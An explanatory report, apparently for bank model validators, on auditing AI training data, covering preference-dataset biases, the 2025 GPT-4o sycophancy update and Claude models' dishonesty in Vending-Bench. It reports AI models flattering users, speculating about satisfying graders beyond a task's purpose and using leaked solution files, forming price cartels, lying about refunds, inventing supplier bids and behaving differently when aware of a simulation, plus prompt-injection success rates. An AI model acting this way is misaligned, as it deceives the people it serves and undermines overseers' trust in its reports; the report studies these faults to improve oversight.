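Here p is the chance that the annotator prefers the first response, z is how much more strongly that response shows the feature, and d is how much longer it is. Banks use the same kind of formula for loan scorecards, with "defaulted" in place of "preferred". A positive b means annotators tend to reward the feature even when the responses are equally long.

The table shows how much some features change a response's chance of winning, in percentage points.

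| Dataset | A rewarded feature | A penalized feature |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by visitors to a site that compares chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text, +19 | Refusing the request, −31 |
| HH-RLHF, conversations about helpfulness and harm | Advice without clarifying questions, +7 | Helping with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| PRISM, conversations about values and controversial topics | Substantive information about abortion, +11 | Declining to give an opinion on a controversy, −14 |
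| Community Alignment, responses written to reflect different values | Practical steps, +17 | Emphasis on sustainability, −34 |

On LMArena, many of the refusals that lost were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning response often contained unsafe content. HH-RLHF's annotators generally preferred the refusal. A developer who combines the two datasets therefore trains the model on contradictory preferences, although their descriptions might suggest that both reward good answers.

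Movva and colleagues showed that a developer can act on such a finding. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then used the changed data to train a reward model, which grades responses during later training. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would get 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly. They did not train a chatbot with this reward model.

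The sustainability result shows why someone still has to read the examples. In the pairs the team read, sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. A model could still learn to avoid the subject where it matters, so the developer might add examples where sustainability is relevant.

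### From patterns to stated assumptions

A developer who has done this work can write down claims such as "preferred responses to dangerous requests refuse less often than rejected ones" or "every question about an invention has a false premise". These claims are close to the assumptions in a loan model, and unlike most datasheet entries, they suggest how the trained model might fail.

But the list of claims is incomplete, and Movva and colleagues measured part of what it misses. Their features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same choices. Bhalla and colleagues' method covers many more features but produces more comparisons than anyone can read. With 814 feature groups and, say, 100 topics, it would make 81,400 comparisons, of which about 4,000 would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone. Checking the differences in both halves of the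 data and ranking them by size makes the list manageable, but a rare and serious problem could be ranked far down.

SURF and TURF have a different blind spot, because they work backward from faults. SURF searches only for types of fault that someone has described, and TURF needs a faulty answer to trace. In their main comparison, Murray and colleagues searched for five types: unnecessary code, unnecessary mathematics, wrongful contradiction, wrongful refusal and ignoring a user's distress. They would have had no reason to search for a fault nobody had thought of, such as an obsession with goblins.

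A bank can run SURF on a model it buys, but the other methods require the training data, and Bhalla and colleagues' method also requires the model's activations. The bank could instead ask the vendor to run these audits and report which patterns it found, what it changed and how the model behaved afterward. A vendor might agree to this more readily than to sharing the data.

A bank that fine-tunes its own complaint sorter has both the data and the model it needs to check an assumption. Suppose most of its fraud examples came from short messages in the bank's app, while its mortgage examples came from long letters. The sorter might learn to label short complaints as fraud. The bank can state the assumption that length does not affect the category, check how length and category are related in its data, and then test the sorter on short and long versions of the same complaints. If the category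 changes with the length, the bank can add long fraud complaints and short mortgage complaints to the data and retrain the sorter.

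## GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7: faults traced to training after release

A bank that trains its own complaint sorter can check its training data when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, because each company had chosen all of the later training and could inspect it. Both still released a model with a fault that they explained only afterward. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released a year later, was dishonest partly because of training meant to teach it business skills.

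### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy.

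OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had wanted the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). One change added a reward signal, a score used in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

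OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

A small example shows how two changes can be safe separately and harmful together. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A second signal, for user approval, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

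R = w·m + (1 − w)·u

Here m is the main score, u is the approval score and w is the weight on the main score. Suppose each of two changes moves a fifth of the weight from the main score to the approval score.

| Version | Weight on main signal | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With either change alone | 80% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
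| With both changes | 60% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favors flattery over the frank answer only when the weight on the main signal is below two-thirds. A reviewer who knew the signals but not their weights could not tell which answer training favored.

### What OpenAI's tests showed

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Users who got the new version seemed to like it.

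The A/B test was weak evidence on this point because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. A lender makes a similar mistake if it tests a scorecard on the loans used to build it.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discourage it, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it.

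OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

A review of the data would have had a better chance of preventing this than of predicting the side effects of the outdated bird names, which almost nobody would have guessed. Anyone who uses thumbs-up ratings as a reward is assuming that users approve of the answers that are good for them. If OpenAI had written that assumption down, a reviewer could have tested it without training a model, by having experts grade a sample of highly rated answers to personal questions. This test might have shown that the ratings reward agreement, but not how much weight they could safely have alongside the other signals, since that depends on the rest of the training.

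Most of the remedies OpenAI announced concern testing and release decisions. It added sycophancy to its pre-release tests, planned to let volunteers try certain updates early, and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

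### Reinforcement learning has no complete dataset to review

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings existed before training, so OpenAI could have read them along with the rated answers. But earlier versions of the model had written those answers, and in reinforcement learning the new model learns from answers it writes during training.

The mix of answers also changes as training proceeds. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are flattering at the start, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5. After ten rounds, 75% of the answers are flattering. If frank answers score higher instead, and each round divides the odds by 1.5, only about 0.1% are flattering after ten rounds. The prompts and the first batch of answers could be identical in the two cases, so a reviewer who read them all could not tell from them whether the model would end up flattering most people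 or almost no one.

A developer can still read the model's answers during or after training. Anthropic describes doing this in the "training data review" section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's attempts at tasks from much of the reinforcement learning process. Opus 4.7 summarized each record and rated how surprising or concerning the behavior was, and researchers read some of the summaries and the records behind them.

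In about 0.1% of attempts, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. It also sometimes recovered the correct solution from files the developers had accidentally left accessible. Anthropic did not find that the speculation led to more bad behavior in use, but agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of a model's tendency to game its training.

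The company uses this review to decide what to look for in the finished model, which makes it useful to a validator. But the reviewer is examining what a partly trained model did, so the review is closer to outcomes analysis than to a review of data selection.

### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic disclosed the fault in Opus 4.7 in the same document, published on 28 May 2026, the month after that model's release. Some of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on resisting other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic "discovered that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left the training out of Opus 4.8.

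Anthropic did not say how or when it discovered this. It gave the case as an example of how it monitors the effects of training environments, which are sets of tasks where a model acts and receives scores. An environment is harder to review than a file of examples because the model's behavior in it depends on what it has learned so far. For instance, if a task scores only profit and the model gets a lower price by lying to a supplier about a rival's offer, its score rises and training reinforces the lie, even if the materials contain no examples of lying. Whether this happened to Opus 4.7 is unknown, because Anthropic did not describe the tasks or how it scored them.

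The best public record of the behavior comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, manage stock and set prices, and its score is its final bank balance. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists behavior the company had seen from Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview: forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

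The business training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Anthropic itself says that it "contributed". Models in the simulation are also told to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance, which encourages ruthless behavior. Opus 4.6 behaved this way too, and Anthropic has linked the business training only to Opus 4.7.

### What Anthropic lost by removing it

Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's measures, and Andon Labs found no deception when the model ran a simulated business. It still fixed prices with competitors, though less often than earlier models, and after one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it rejected an unethical plan, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had often given ethical reasons. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, so it might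 behave differently in a real business.

Opus 4.8 also earned much less. The table shows the final balances Anthropic reported at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before acting.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also reports that Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted.

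Some of the loss probably had other causes. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty at times. The gap of about 27% at high effort is therefore a better indication of the effect of removing the training than the 73% gap at maximum effort, but even the smaller gap is between two models that may differ in many other ways.

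The removal may have had a cost outside the simulation too. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. When the models operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 7.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7, with reasoning on and without extra safeguards. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that this happened because Anthropic stopped training the model to deal with adversaries. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it, and the results for web browsing point the other way. There, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 40% against Opus 4.7. (The attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put it at a disadvantage.)

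### The behavior returned in later models

When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without making the model less ethical. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the new Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models' behavior.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Andon Labs had it compete with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, each running a vending machine on the same simulated San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI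 Risks* (2026) reports that this was a record for the simulation and that Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds.

Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behavior. Both results can be true, because a model may behave well across a wide range of test conversations and badly when it is competing for money. The card has no section on Vending-Bench, although the Opus 4.8 card has one. A bank would learn more from the simulation if it wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers, and more from the audit if it wants a model to answer customers' questions.

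The bank would learn almost nothing about this difference from Anthropic's description of the training data. Scammers easily cheated one model, and the other invented bids to gain an advantage, but Anthropic describes the data for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the same words, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

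### How records of components helped

Better records still helped the developers. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days because it had kept the previous version, and it could name likely causes because it knew which changes it had combined. Anthropic could leave out the business training because it had tracked that training as a separate component. If it had known only that the model was dishonest, it would have had to add more training against dishonesty and hope this outweighed the cause.

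A record like this also lets developers test a suspected cause. An update with ten changes has 1,024 possible combinations, too many to train and compare, but leaving out one change at a time takes only ten training runs. In the example with two reward changes, removing either one would make the frank answer win again, so this method would identify both. It would fail if either of two changes could cause the fault alone, since removing one would leave the other. OpenAI reported no such experiment in its 2025 accounts, so its explanation is less certain than one confirmed by retraining.

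The stated purpose of Opus 4.7's business training was to protect the model from adversarial agents. A reader who knew this could have predicted that a model without the training would be easier to scam, but would have had little basis for predicting the training's side effect. A bank can likewise use a vendor's list of training components to decide which abilities to retest after an update.

To do that, the bank has to know that an update has happened. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and it did not describe the changes in enough detail in its release notes. A bank whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend would have been using a model that had the same name as the one it had tested but behaved noticeably differently.
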